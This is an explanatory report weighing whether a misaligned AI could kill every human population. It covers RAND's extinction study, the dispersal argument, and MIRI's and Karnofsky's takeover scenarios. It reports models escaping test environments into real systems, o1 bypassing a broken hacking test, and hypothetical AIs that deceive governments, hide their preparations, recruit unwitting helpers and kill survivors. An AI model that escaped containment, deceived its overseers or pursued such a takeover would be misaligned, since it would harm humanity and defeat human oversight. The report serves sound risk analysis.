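# Could a misaligned AI reach and kill every human population?

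## What the question asks

The question is whether an AI system pursuing goals nobody meant it to have could cause the death of every living person. According to Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, has been publishing papers on this possibility since at least 2008. The argument is partly about what goals such a system would have and partly about whether it could physically kill everyone. More than eight billion people live in cities, on farms, on remote islands and at polar stations. To kill them all, whether as a goal or a side effect, an AI would need a means that worked in all of those places.

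The subject reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two days after Coxon posted, his announcement had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

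Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, TechSpot (2026) reported. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, which might arise once AI systems begin to improve themselves. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how such a system would wipe people out. According to Shulman (2026), in *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity*, the exchange left people asking how the catastrophe might unfold and why anyone who believed it could happen would go on building the technology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* took up the first question and offered biological and chemical weapons, huge cyberattacks and a concentration of power that brings civilization down. That list does not explain how any of these dangers would reach every last person.

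Other readers rejected the warning. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to go public, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Goedecke replies that people in this field have been stating the same belief for two decades, since it was pure science fiction. The computer scientist Cal Newport raised a more technical objection. The systems in question are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that such programs can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do a lot of harm.

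None of this bears much on the physical question of whether all eight billion people could die. Hubinger can be sincere and still be wrong about that. Newport's objection, if it is right, stops the argument at an earlier step, before anyone has to ask about remote islands. The size of the audience isn't evidence either way. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a belief can spread by repetition alone, whether it is true or false.

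The heads of the largest AI companies had signed a statement about this risk three years earlier. On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some later articles give the year as 2024, including Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND. The statement is about priorities, and it doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction either.

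### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

People mean different things by AI "doom." Human extinction is the death of every living human. Civilizational collapse is the loss of the institutions and industry that support modern life, with people still alive. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of influence over its own future, whether or not people survive.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. A takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. A lasting takeover would disempower humanity more or less by definition, but it need not kill anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the wider challenges of rapid AI progress, describes a common view that everything depends on alignment, and that if alignment fails, humanity is permanently disempowered. The claim that humanity would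 also go extinct goes further than this view.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) base their analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* on this separation. They argue that global disruption does not imply collapse and that collapse does not imply extinction, so each step needs its own evidence. Their reasons are that populations live far apart, some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, and people can adapt after institutions fail. A process that devastates the world's institutions would need "an additional mechanism" to kill everyone who remained.

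Shulman classes a cyberattack that knocks out power grids and financial networks across several continents as a catastrophe short of extinction. Such an attack could break down social order in every rich country and kill enormous numbers of people who depend on pumped water and delivered food, but a farming village that never had a grid connection would lose far less. Strong evidence that an AI could carry out the attack would therefore be strong evidence that it could cause collapse, but rather weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

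Evidence about control has the same limit. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Those incidents are good reason to worry about whether developers can contain their systems, but they aren't evidence about whether a system that had escaped for good could kill people who own no computer. Some loss-of-control scenarios also involve no deaths, such as one Shulman describes in which people gradually hand over their decisions to machines until they can no longer steer, or even understand, where their society is going.

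The press coverage shows how easily these claims are confused. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted him, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) used the same quote under a headline about extinction. But "most people" leaves room for survivors, and his first sentence mentions loss of control but no deaths. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which may be a sensible way to express alarm but doesn't help readers work out what the evidence has to support.

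Separating extinction from other catastrophes also matters to people who worry about AI, because proof that no AI could kill everyone would not make a takeover or the deaths of several billion people any less likely.

### Motive, means and reach

Anyone who predicts that an AI will cause human extinction is claiming that it would aim for extinction or at least do things that led to it, that it could gain the means, and that those means would reach everyone.

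Hubinger's figure covers all of these, together with the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade at all. A little probability theory shows what the figure commits him to. The chance that several things all happen can never exceed the chance that the last of them happens, given the others. So anyone who puts extinction above 10% overall must also put the chance of reaching everyone above 10%, supposing that a misaligned AI exists and has gained the means. If the earlier steps are themselves uncertain, the figure for reach has to be higher still. With an even chance that everything before it comes true, for instance, reach would need a probability above 20%. (Hubinger's number may also include people using AI as a weapon against other people, which is a separate worry with its own motives.)

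This report is about reach, meaning whether a misaligned AI could get to and kill every human population. Reach can be studied by assuming the motive, as Vermeer's team at RAND did when it asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try. The report considers means where reach depends on them. For example, if an AI could kill the last survivors only by running factories for years, their fate would depend on whether it could keep those factories going after most of the workforce had died.

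An AI's motive still matters, because it affects how far the threat extends. Goedecke writes that an AI might kill people deliberately, to stop them from getting in its way, or in passing, much as a road crew paves over an anthill. An AI that kills deliberately has a reason to look for survivors, at least while they could still interfere with it. A small group on a distant island might never matter to an indifferent AI. But an indifferent AI might still kill everyone without looking for them, by changing the air, the temperature or the land so much that nobody could live anywhere.

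### The last fraction

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Even if 99% of them died, 82 million people would still be alive.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 8,000 |
| 99.99999999% | fewer than one |

The 82 million survivors in the top row equal almost a quarter of the present population of the United States. For no one to survive, the share killed would have to rise from 99% to 99.99999999%. Every two nines added to the percentage cut the number of survivors by a factor of a hundred. Vermeer's article suggests that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

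It helps to split the share killed into two parts. Suppose a catastrophe reaches a share *r* of humanity and kills a share *d* of the people it reaches. Out of *N* people, the number left is then

*N* × (1 − *r* × *d*).

If a catastrophe kills everyone exposed to it (*d* = 1) but misses one person in ten thousand, 820,000 people survive. The formula gives the same number for a catastrophe that reaches everyone and spares one in ten thousand, but the survivors would be in very different positions. Those who live through a catastrophe that reached everyone are likely to be scattered individuals in a ruined world, while those it never reached are more likely to be whole communities, with their families, tools and food supplies intact. The deadliness of a weapon or a disease is therefore only part of the question, and often the easier part.

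The formula also counts only the initial deaths. Survivors could starve in the following years, or have too few children to replace themselves. Since a group that is bound to die out can still be alive, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population's loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction. They also ask that any estimate state the period it covers, because predicting that no one will be alive after ten years is different from predicting that no one will be alive after five hundred.

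Goedecke thinks that anyone who distinguishes between AI killing 99% of humanity and killing 100% is close to conceding the argument, since people who expected either outcome would want the same policies. This seems right for preventing a takeover, because nobody would relax their precautions on hearing that 82 million people might live. It is less convincing for everything else. If some people would survive, stored food, protected knowledge and isolated settlements could decide whether humanity recovers, but they are useless if nobody would. Whether there are any later generations also depends on the difference.

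Goedecke's second reply, which addresses the physical question more directly, is that an AI able to kill almost everyone is probably clever enough to kill the rest somehow. That may be true, but the survivors would be the people whom the AI's method had failed to reach or kill, so its success against everyone else is a poor guide to how well it would work on them. Killing them might well take a different method, which Goedecke does not specify.

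### Three published positions

Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all, whatever tools it had. This is the dispersal argument. After its study, the team thought extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that superhuman AI would kill everyone if it were built soon with methods like today's. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building it would be "a death sentence". In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that the AI could kill everyone without being hostile or searching for survivors. If it used the sun's energy for its own purposes, the Earth would freeze and anyone still hiding there would die.

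A reply to that post takes the intermediate position that an AI takeover could quite plausibly kill billions of people, but that this is far from certain because keeping the planet habitable might require very little of a powerful AI. People who hold this view expect that some of humanity would probably survive.

Soares and Vermeer partly answer different questions. Vermeer starts from dangers that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals and disease, and asks how many people would survive them. Soares starts from an AI that already controls the world and has the time and industry to remake it, so how widely people are spread across the planet matters much less.

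## The case that people are too many and too scattered

People can accept the dispersal argument and still think AI is dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, writes in his 2023 essay *p(doom)* that he can think of a lot of ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe, by which he means an incident that kills 1% or more of the population. He finds extinction much harder to picture, because it would mean killing "every human in every nook and cranny on earth".

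Marcus, Vermeer and others who share this view rely on six premises between them:

1. More than eight billion people live in nearly every habitable part of the planet, and some of them depend very little on the rest. (Empirical, and not in dispute.)
2. Every known means of mass killing would miss some of these people, or fail to kill some of those it reached. (Empirical, but only a separate check of each means can establish it.)
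3. The people still alive would notice the danger and adapt, by isolating themselves, moving, or finding other food. (Empirical: a prediction about behaviour that rests on past disasters.)
4. At least one surviving group would be large enough, and have enough to live on, to last for many generations. (Empirical: a matter of biology and supplies.)
5. An AI could not go on to kill these groups, because the industry it depends on would have stopped when most of the workforce died. (Empirical in principle, but it concerns machines that nobody has built.)
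6. Nothing that an AI might invent would change any of this. (Not empirical: a judgement about things that nobody has observed.)

If all six are true, no AI could cause human extinction.

The argument relies on the fact that an AI would have to destroy every group to kill everyone. Suppose it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 500 isolated communities. If each outcome is independent of the others, the chance that at least one community survives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. These numbers are made up, but they show why a method that almost always works might still fail to cause extinction. The argument's weakness is that being scattered helps only against dangers that have to succeed separately in each place. If a single change to the atmosphere had a 99% chance of making the whole planet uninhabitable, all 500 communities would share the same fate, and the chance of any survivors would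 be 1%.

Supporters also appeal to history. Marcus points out that Covid killed about one person in a thousand. Nidhi Kalra, a RAND researcher, told a panel that humans are "an incredibly resilient species, looking back over millions of years", according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Two of the other RAND researchers on the panel thought that AI threatened humanity's future, though not only by killing people. The historical record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any species that can look back over its history has survived so far, even if only by luck, and because nothing in those millions of years was trying to find the survivors.

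Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes the case from logistics in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. In chess, you can be sure that a much better player will beat you even if you don't know how. Kaveh thinks this reasoning fails in the physical world, where moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time and preparations for a worldwide attack would be impossible to hide. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone could be dead by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could ever happen, since slow transport would delay extinction more than prevent it.

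### The RAND study

Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested the argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer proposed the project and describes the team as a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Lathrop and Moon had contributed to an earlier RAND assessment of global catastrophes, Lathrop on artificial intelligence and Moon on nuclear war (RAND, 2024).

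All three were sceptical that AI could cause extinction, and they set out to refute their own hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". A single convincing scenario would refute it. But because the hypothesis says "conclusively", a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor exclude would not be enough.

The team counted only the death of the whole species. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they wanted to take the risk of extinction seriously, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society wasn't enough. This makes the study unusually useful here, because the team couldn't treat evidence that billions would die as evidence that everyone would.

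The RAND team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate interference with the climate, which they called malicious geoengineering. They picked these because people commonly regard nuclear war, disease and climate change as threats to human existence. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the work as three simulations, but Vermeer describes a desk study in which the team worked through how an AI might exploit each threat.

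The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons, largely because the world has too few warheads to kill so many scattered people. They could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but would not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction by pathogen was communities that cut themselves off. They found geoengineering to be "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", because some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, but they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to that scenario.

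Vermeer's magazine article makes a stronger claim about disease than the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable. The article describes pandemics as "a plausible extinction threat", while in the report the authors say only that they could not rule out such a threat. The report's wording is the safer guide to what the team established because it leaves open how likely the scenario is.

The dispersal argument did not fully hold up when the team tested it. It was strongest against nuclear weapons, whose worst effects are concentrated around their targets, weaker against disease, which people carry with them, and weakest against a change to the air that everyone shares. This is what we would expect if scattering protects people only from dangers that must reach them one place at a time. The team doubted AI's role in the geoengineering scenario, but if people could overheat the planet without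 an AI's help, the premise that every known means would leave survivors is still false. The remaining question is whether an AI could do it too.

### What an AI would need

The team used the three scenarios to list four things an AI would need to kill everyone. It concluded that an AI that lacked any one of them would fail.

The AI would need extinction as its objective. The team thinks none of these scenarios could end in extinction by accident, because each involves obstacles that only a determined actor would keep trying to overcome. Even if a war started by mistake, hunting down the last survivors would have to be deliberate. This requirement depends a good deal on which scenarios the team chose, and it does not cover Soares's case of an AI that freezes the Earth as a side effect.

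The AI would also need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants. To pose a comparable threat with disease, it would need human helpers or robots that can do many kinds of work.

Human help and concealment are a single item on the list because both depend on persuading or deceiving people. An AI without its own workforce would have to get people to act for it, probably without their knowing what they were working on. It would also have to keep governments and inspectors from finding out until it was too late to stop it. The geoengineering scenario would require the most help and concealment, because the AI would need manufacturing on a very large scale and would have to hide the work, its purpose and its effects.

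Lastly, the AI would need to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep operating without people. To cause extinction, it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, when the engineers who keep the power stations and data centres running would be dying too. According to the team, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would therefore rely on human labour at first but have to manage without it by the end. If it killed people faster than it could replace their work, it would disable itself while some people were still alive.

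These four requirements are not independent, so multiplying a modest probability for each would understate the chance of an AI meeting all of them. An AI clever enough to deceive several governments for years is also more likely to be good at designing robots and running factories. If one advance in ability was enough to meet most of the requirements, the chance of an AI meeting all four could be close to the chance of that advance. The objective is a partial exception, since a very capable AI need not want anyone dead.

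Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer also notes that developers were already building more autonomous systems and had seen AI capable of scheming and deception. The list is therefore better read as a description of what to watch for than as proof that such an AI is impossible.

### Time to respond, and the case against halting AI

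The RAND team also judged that threats of this kind would probably unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Governments could notice a process that takes years, and if the AI needs human help, many people could refuse or report it. Contributors to the magazine Noema similarly argue that any path to extinction by a rogue superintelligence would pass a series of checkpoints that would serve as warnings.

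How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the warning signs. The team's list of four requirements includes the ability to hide, so people might miss the preparations of an AI that met them all. Time also helps less when the damage is hard to undo. The strongest warming gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so people who found out late could stop further releases but would still have to live with the earlier ones.

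Vermeer's team does not think the remaining risk is a reason to stop developing AI. The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should avoid actions that might do terrible harm even if the harm is uncertain, seems to favour stopping. But Vermeer writes that shutting AI down makes sense "only if people don't care much about the benefits", and argues that because people do care, they shouldn't give those benefits up to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain.

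This is the weakest part of the case, and it doesn't follow from the study. Someone could care a great deal about the benefits of AI and still want to wait for them, since a pause would delay most of them, while extinction would end them for good. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood. The team gives no figure for either. It doubted that forecasts of AI extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, are of much use to policymakers. That scepticism may be fair, but calling the risk "highly uncertain" doesn't show that it is "very unlikely", because a risk that nobody can estimate might be larger than people fear as well as smaller.

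The team's positive advice is easier to accept. It recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most, and improving surveillance for pandemics. All of these would make extinction less likely, whether the cause was an AI, a government or an accident. The team also recommends AI safety research, even to people who don't believe in the extinction risk, because it expects the same work to reduce smaller but more certain harms.

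### Marcus on diversity

Marcus adds to the RAND hypothesis in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, a July 2025 essay: "Humans are genetically diverse, geographically diverse, and remarkably resourceful." He thought AI might kill some people but doubted that it would kill everyone. In the essay, he recalls debating Liron Shapira on the Doom Debates podcast that May. Shapira thought doom was likely, while Marcus had thought it vanishingly unlikely, partly because he did not expect AI to turn malicious soon.

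Genetic and geographic diversity protect against different things. Genetic diversity matters mostly for disease, since people differ in how susceptible they are and an infection that kills most of them may spare a few. It offers hardly any protection against extreme heat or an attack by machines. Geographic diversity helps only against dangers that strike one place at a time. The two together protect better than either alone, because an infection would have to reach isolated people and also overcome their differences in immunity.

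Marcus has kept roughly the same argument, but his confidence in it has varied. In June 2023 he told the news agency AFP that the existential threats might be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). He took much the same view in his *p(doom)* essay but refused to put the risk at zero. He also gave a warning there that applies to other sceptics. He could not think of a compelling way for machines to kill everyone, but he said this proved very little, because people had once been unable to imagine aircraft or nuclear weapons.

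By July 2025 Marcus had raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". The same essay repeats that humans are "obviously genetically and geographically diverse", but he now worried about a very powerful and reckless person with a worldwide presence and an AI that nobody properly controlled. He named Elon Musk, whose company had just released its Grok 4 model. Marcus's list of dangerous conditions included Musk's hope of building billions of robots. That many robots could reach many of the places where scattered people live, but Marcus put the chance of their arriving this decade near zero, and the chance for the next decade not much higher. The essay ends with the fear of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which falls well short of extinction.

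Marcus again took a middle position when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." A year later, after Coxon's resignation, he was more impatient. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen anyone in that camp explain with any sophistication how it and a hostile motive would together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He calls the Yudkowsky and Soares book the best attempt so far but finds that part unconvincing. In another post that week, quoted by Talking Points Memo, he disagreed with Coxon about timing but found the account of how people at the companies think disconcerting and plausible.

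Marcus still believes that human diversity and resourcefulness make extinction unlikely, but he no longer treats the chance as negligible, as he did in May 2025. He reasonably demands an explanation, as does Kaveh, but the lack of a good one doesn't mean extinction is impossible, as his own remark about aircraft shows.

### What the argument takes for granted

The RAND hypothesis covers "any tools hypothetically at its disposal", but the team tested only three, all based on known dangers. Vermeer mentions the claim that a superintelligence would use nanotechnology or other novel inventions, which the team did not test. This was sensible for researchers who wanted evidence, since nobody can measure the effects of a weapon that doesn't exist. But it leaves the last of the six premises, that no invention would change the conclusion, without support. This gap matters more the further beyond human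 science one expects a superintelligence to get.

The team also assessed each route separately. It acknowledges that a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together", and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Two disasters that would each leave survivors might together leave none. Suppose each spares one person in ten thousand. If surviving one is unrelated to surviving the other, only about 82 of today's 8.2 billion people live through both, but if the same remote communities escape both, 820,000 people do. Dispersal suggests that the truth is nearer the higher number, because isolation protects against many dangers at once, but assessing the routes separately can't show how much nearer.

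Finally, the argument assumes that people remain free to respond. Communities can isolate themselves, governments can inspect factories, and engineers can switch off a data centre only if nobody stops them. This is a fair assumption while humans still run the world and the AI has to work in secret, but it fails after a successful takeover. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the AI would then no longer have reason to hurry.

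## The case that an AI in control would leave no one alive

The Observatory objects mainly to RAND's imagined order of events. It expects an AI to take control first, because taking control would be much easier than killing everyone, and thinks the last survivors could die at any time afterwards.

People who make this argument can accept that humanity is scattered and that no known weapon would reach all of it. Their scenario is roughly that an AI takes over the world's governments, armies and industry, or becomes so powerful that these no longer matter. Survivors can't organise a response, so the AI doesn't need to kill them quickly. Over the following years or centuries everyone dies, either as a by-product of what the AI builds or because it kills people who might interfere with it.

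AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reaches this conclusion while accepting much of the dispersal argument. The site, where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, agrees that many people would survive a global nuclear war and that an AI might ignore remote communities as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilization. But those communities would still have to live with whatever the AI was doing to the planet. The site points out that a technological civilization "isn't confined to a blast radius" as a bomb is, and that nobody can become immune to it.

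### Rotterdam

The Observatory uses the Netherlands in May 1940 to show how few deaths a takeover might require. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, the country of 9 million surrendered because the Dutch considered further resistance meaningless. That is about one death for every 7,800 people in the country.

The example shows that a conqueror needn't kill most of the people it wants to rule, and that a credible threat can do much to make them surrender. The percentage is less informative, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a German army was already deep inside the country and the air force could bomb other cities. An AI would need something equivalent to that army before anyone had a reason to surrender to it.

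Surrender also depends on what people expect to happen next. Most of the Dutch could expect to go on living and working under occupation, and the occupiers wanted the farms and factories to keep running. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all, or had no use for them, would have far less reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or offer terms it didn't plan to keep. It would also have to deceive many governments, since no government can surrender for the whole world.

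In the five years after the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could hardly have done without control of its population registers, railways and police. Yet thousands survived, many of them in hiding, even though the country was small and the occupiers were hunting for them. Control let the occupiers kill far more people than the bombing had, but they still hadn't reached everyone when Allied armies ended the occupation. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no outside army and no deadline. The Observatory made a similar argument in reply to a reader's challenge, pointing to the many genocides in history and adding that an AI would have "billions of years" to carry out whatever plan it had.

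The same reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question and ought to give a concrete example. This is partly fair, since the RAND team had asked whether an AI could kill everyone and the Observatory answered that it could take power. Still, if power makes extinction much easier, the team did leave out an important route. The main difficulty would then be taking power rather than killing eight billion people, and nobody has shown that taking power is easy. The Observatory calls its scenario speculative and says that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

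RAND has since studied the struggle for control too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines last resorts against an AI that has already spread around the world, including a shutdown of the entire internet. Vermeer, RAND's best-known sceptic about extinction, doesn't assume that such an AI could simply be shut down, and complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

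### How an AI might win

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now heads, bases its case for a takeover on speed of thought. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI compares a superintelligence, at the very least, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people do. At that speed, they would do about two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

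MIRI admits that faster thinking wouldn't speed up everything else, just as a car that went a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times faster. It replies that a fast thinker could work as the designers of space probes do, relying on careful planning and simulation because real tests are slow and expensive. Careful planning would reduce the number of experiments, but the AI would still have to move steel and other materials, so Kaveh's complaint about logistics still has some force. It has less force after a takeover, when an AI could build slowly and in plain view.

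MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts and would need only one to work. In the dispersal argument, by contrast, humanity needs only one success, the survival of a single community. But the takeover attempts would not be independent, because people who had just defeated one would be looking for the next and might shut down many AI systems in the meantime. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that the first AI to try might well be too weak to succeed, in which case its failure would warn humanity.

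The journalist Kelsey Piper finds this part of the case the most convincing. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Argument, she compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to a class of five-year-olds' plan to raid the biscuit tin. The children can't tell which clues will give them away, because they don't know what adults know. But she also thinks the book depends on a premise it hardly defends, that nobody could build a system that is superhuman at answering questions without also giving it long-term goals of its own. If that premise is false, people might get most of what they want from AI without creating the adversary the book describes. Piper doesn't find this very reassuring, because several companies say they are trying to build a general superintelligence.

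An older version of the case does not require superintelligence. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He imagined a human-level system arriving around 2036 that took 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The calculations used in training would be enough to run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained it could run some 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and improve their own software, so their number might soon reach the billions.

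Karnofsky's essay is about defeat, which he defines as humans being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and two of those three outcomes leave people alive. He also assumes that the copies would work together against people. When asked why they would, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that systems built in very similar ways might well have similar goals.

Some of what Karnofsky had to imagine now exists. Piper reported in 2025 that AI agents were running social media accounts and vending machines, organising events and persuading people to give them money, although they weren't good at it. A year later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were breaking out of test environments and into real computer systems. The expected timetable has also shortened, and in early 2025 MIRI was already unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. For many newer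 models, however, Karnofsky's method overestimates how many copies the machines that trained them can run, because these models reason at length before they answer and each copy therefore needs more computing power.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a newer form of the same idea in their book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, while a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. They argue that an AI could get help from people, and cite a language model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is decent evidence that people will give money to an AI that asks openly, but it falls far short of showing that they would help one overthrow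 their government.

### Why the survivors would die

Soares and MIRI still need reasons why an AI that had already won would go on to kill the people who were left.

One reason an AI might kill everyone is to prevent a rival. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to stop them, especially as they would be trying to defeat the surveillance. This is a strong reason to destroy chip factories and data centres, and perhaps to kill the people who know how to rebuild them, but a weak reason to kill a few hundred fishermen on an island, since they couldn't build a computer in a century.

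A second reason is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day, though he warns that he hadn't checked the figure for years. If it's right, burning every forest, animal and person on Earth would give an AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight over the same area. An indifferent AI could take both, as Soares would point out, but the extra energy is a small, one-off gain that an AI with any reason to leave people alone could easily forgo.

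The by-products of rapid growth in factories, power plants and computing after a takeover are a much more serious danger. MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, partly through waste heat. AISafety.info describes how an AI might cover the Earth with infrastructure, cool it to make computing more efficient, or take it apart for raw materials. If an AI's factories covered a thousandth of the Earth's land and their area kept doubling, they would cover all of it after ten doublings, so living somewhere remote would protect a community for a few doublings at most.

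Only this last kind of death would reach everyone without a search, so the claim that *no one* would be left depends mainly on how far the AI's building goes, and much less on how it wins the war. Growth does tend to slow when materials, energy and space run short, as commenters argued to Soares. But extinction depends on whether growth would stop before the planet became unlivable, and an AI that didn't need air, water or crops would have no obvious reason to stop by then.

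### Whether it might stop early

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) uses an analogy to dispute the view that an AI would leave the Earth alone because space is large enough for it to get resources elsewhere. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it, because people give up even trivial sums only for things they want.

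The analogy answers the argument from size, but it depends heavily on the AI having no interest in people at all. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, noting that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted it.

An AI might want only a modest amount and stop there. Yudkowsky thinks developers would treat such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that a lazy AI might itself build a hard-working assistant. He points to OpenAI's 2024 test of its o1 model's hacking skills. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and instead of giving up, the model found another way into the test system and started the program itself. This is good evidence that training on difficult problems produces persistence, but not that it produces unlimited ambition. The model was persisting at its assigned task, and a system can be relentless about finishing a job without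 wanting to do anything more afterwards.

Trade offers people less protection than they might hope. Two countries can both gain from trading even when one is better at making everything, and some optimists infer that a superintelligence would keep people as trading partners. Yudkowsky objects that the theory assumes both partners continue to exist. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their labour was no longer worth the cost of their feed. A writer in Live Science asks why a sensible AI would get rid of the people who are already building its server farms and power supplies. That is a good reason for it to keep them while it depends on human workers, as AI Impacts also argues, but not after that.

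There are far fewer horses than there were before the car, as the argument predicts, but they aren't extinct. Soares says the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Yudkowsky and Soares also write about orangutans in their book, according to AI Frontiers. People destroy orangutans' forests for the land, without any ill will, yet orangutans still exist, partly because some people want them to. These comparisons support a collapse in human numbers better than they support extinction, unless the AI has none of the concern for humans that some people have for these animals.

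Unlimited time also creates a problem for the argument. It would make extinction easy to achieve, but an AI that can wait for centuries would also lose very little by building somewhere else first, or by taking a few extra years to keep the Earth habitable. MIRI's scenario, in which the planet is wrecked within months, requires an AI in a great hurry, and an AI that no one can challenge has no clear reason to hurry.

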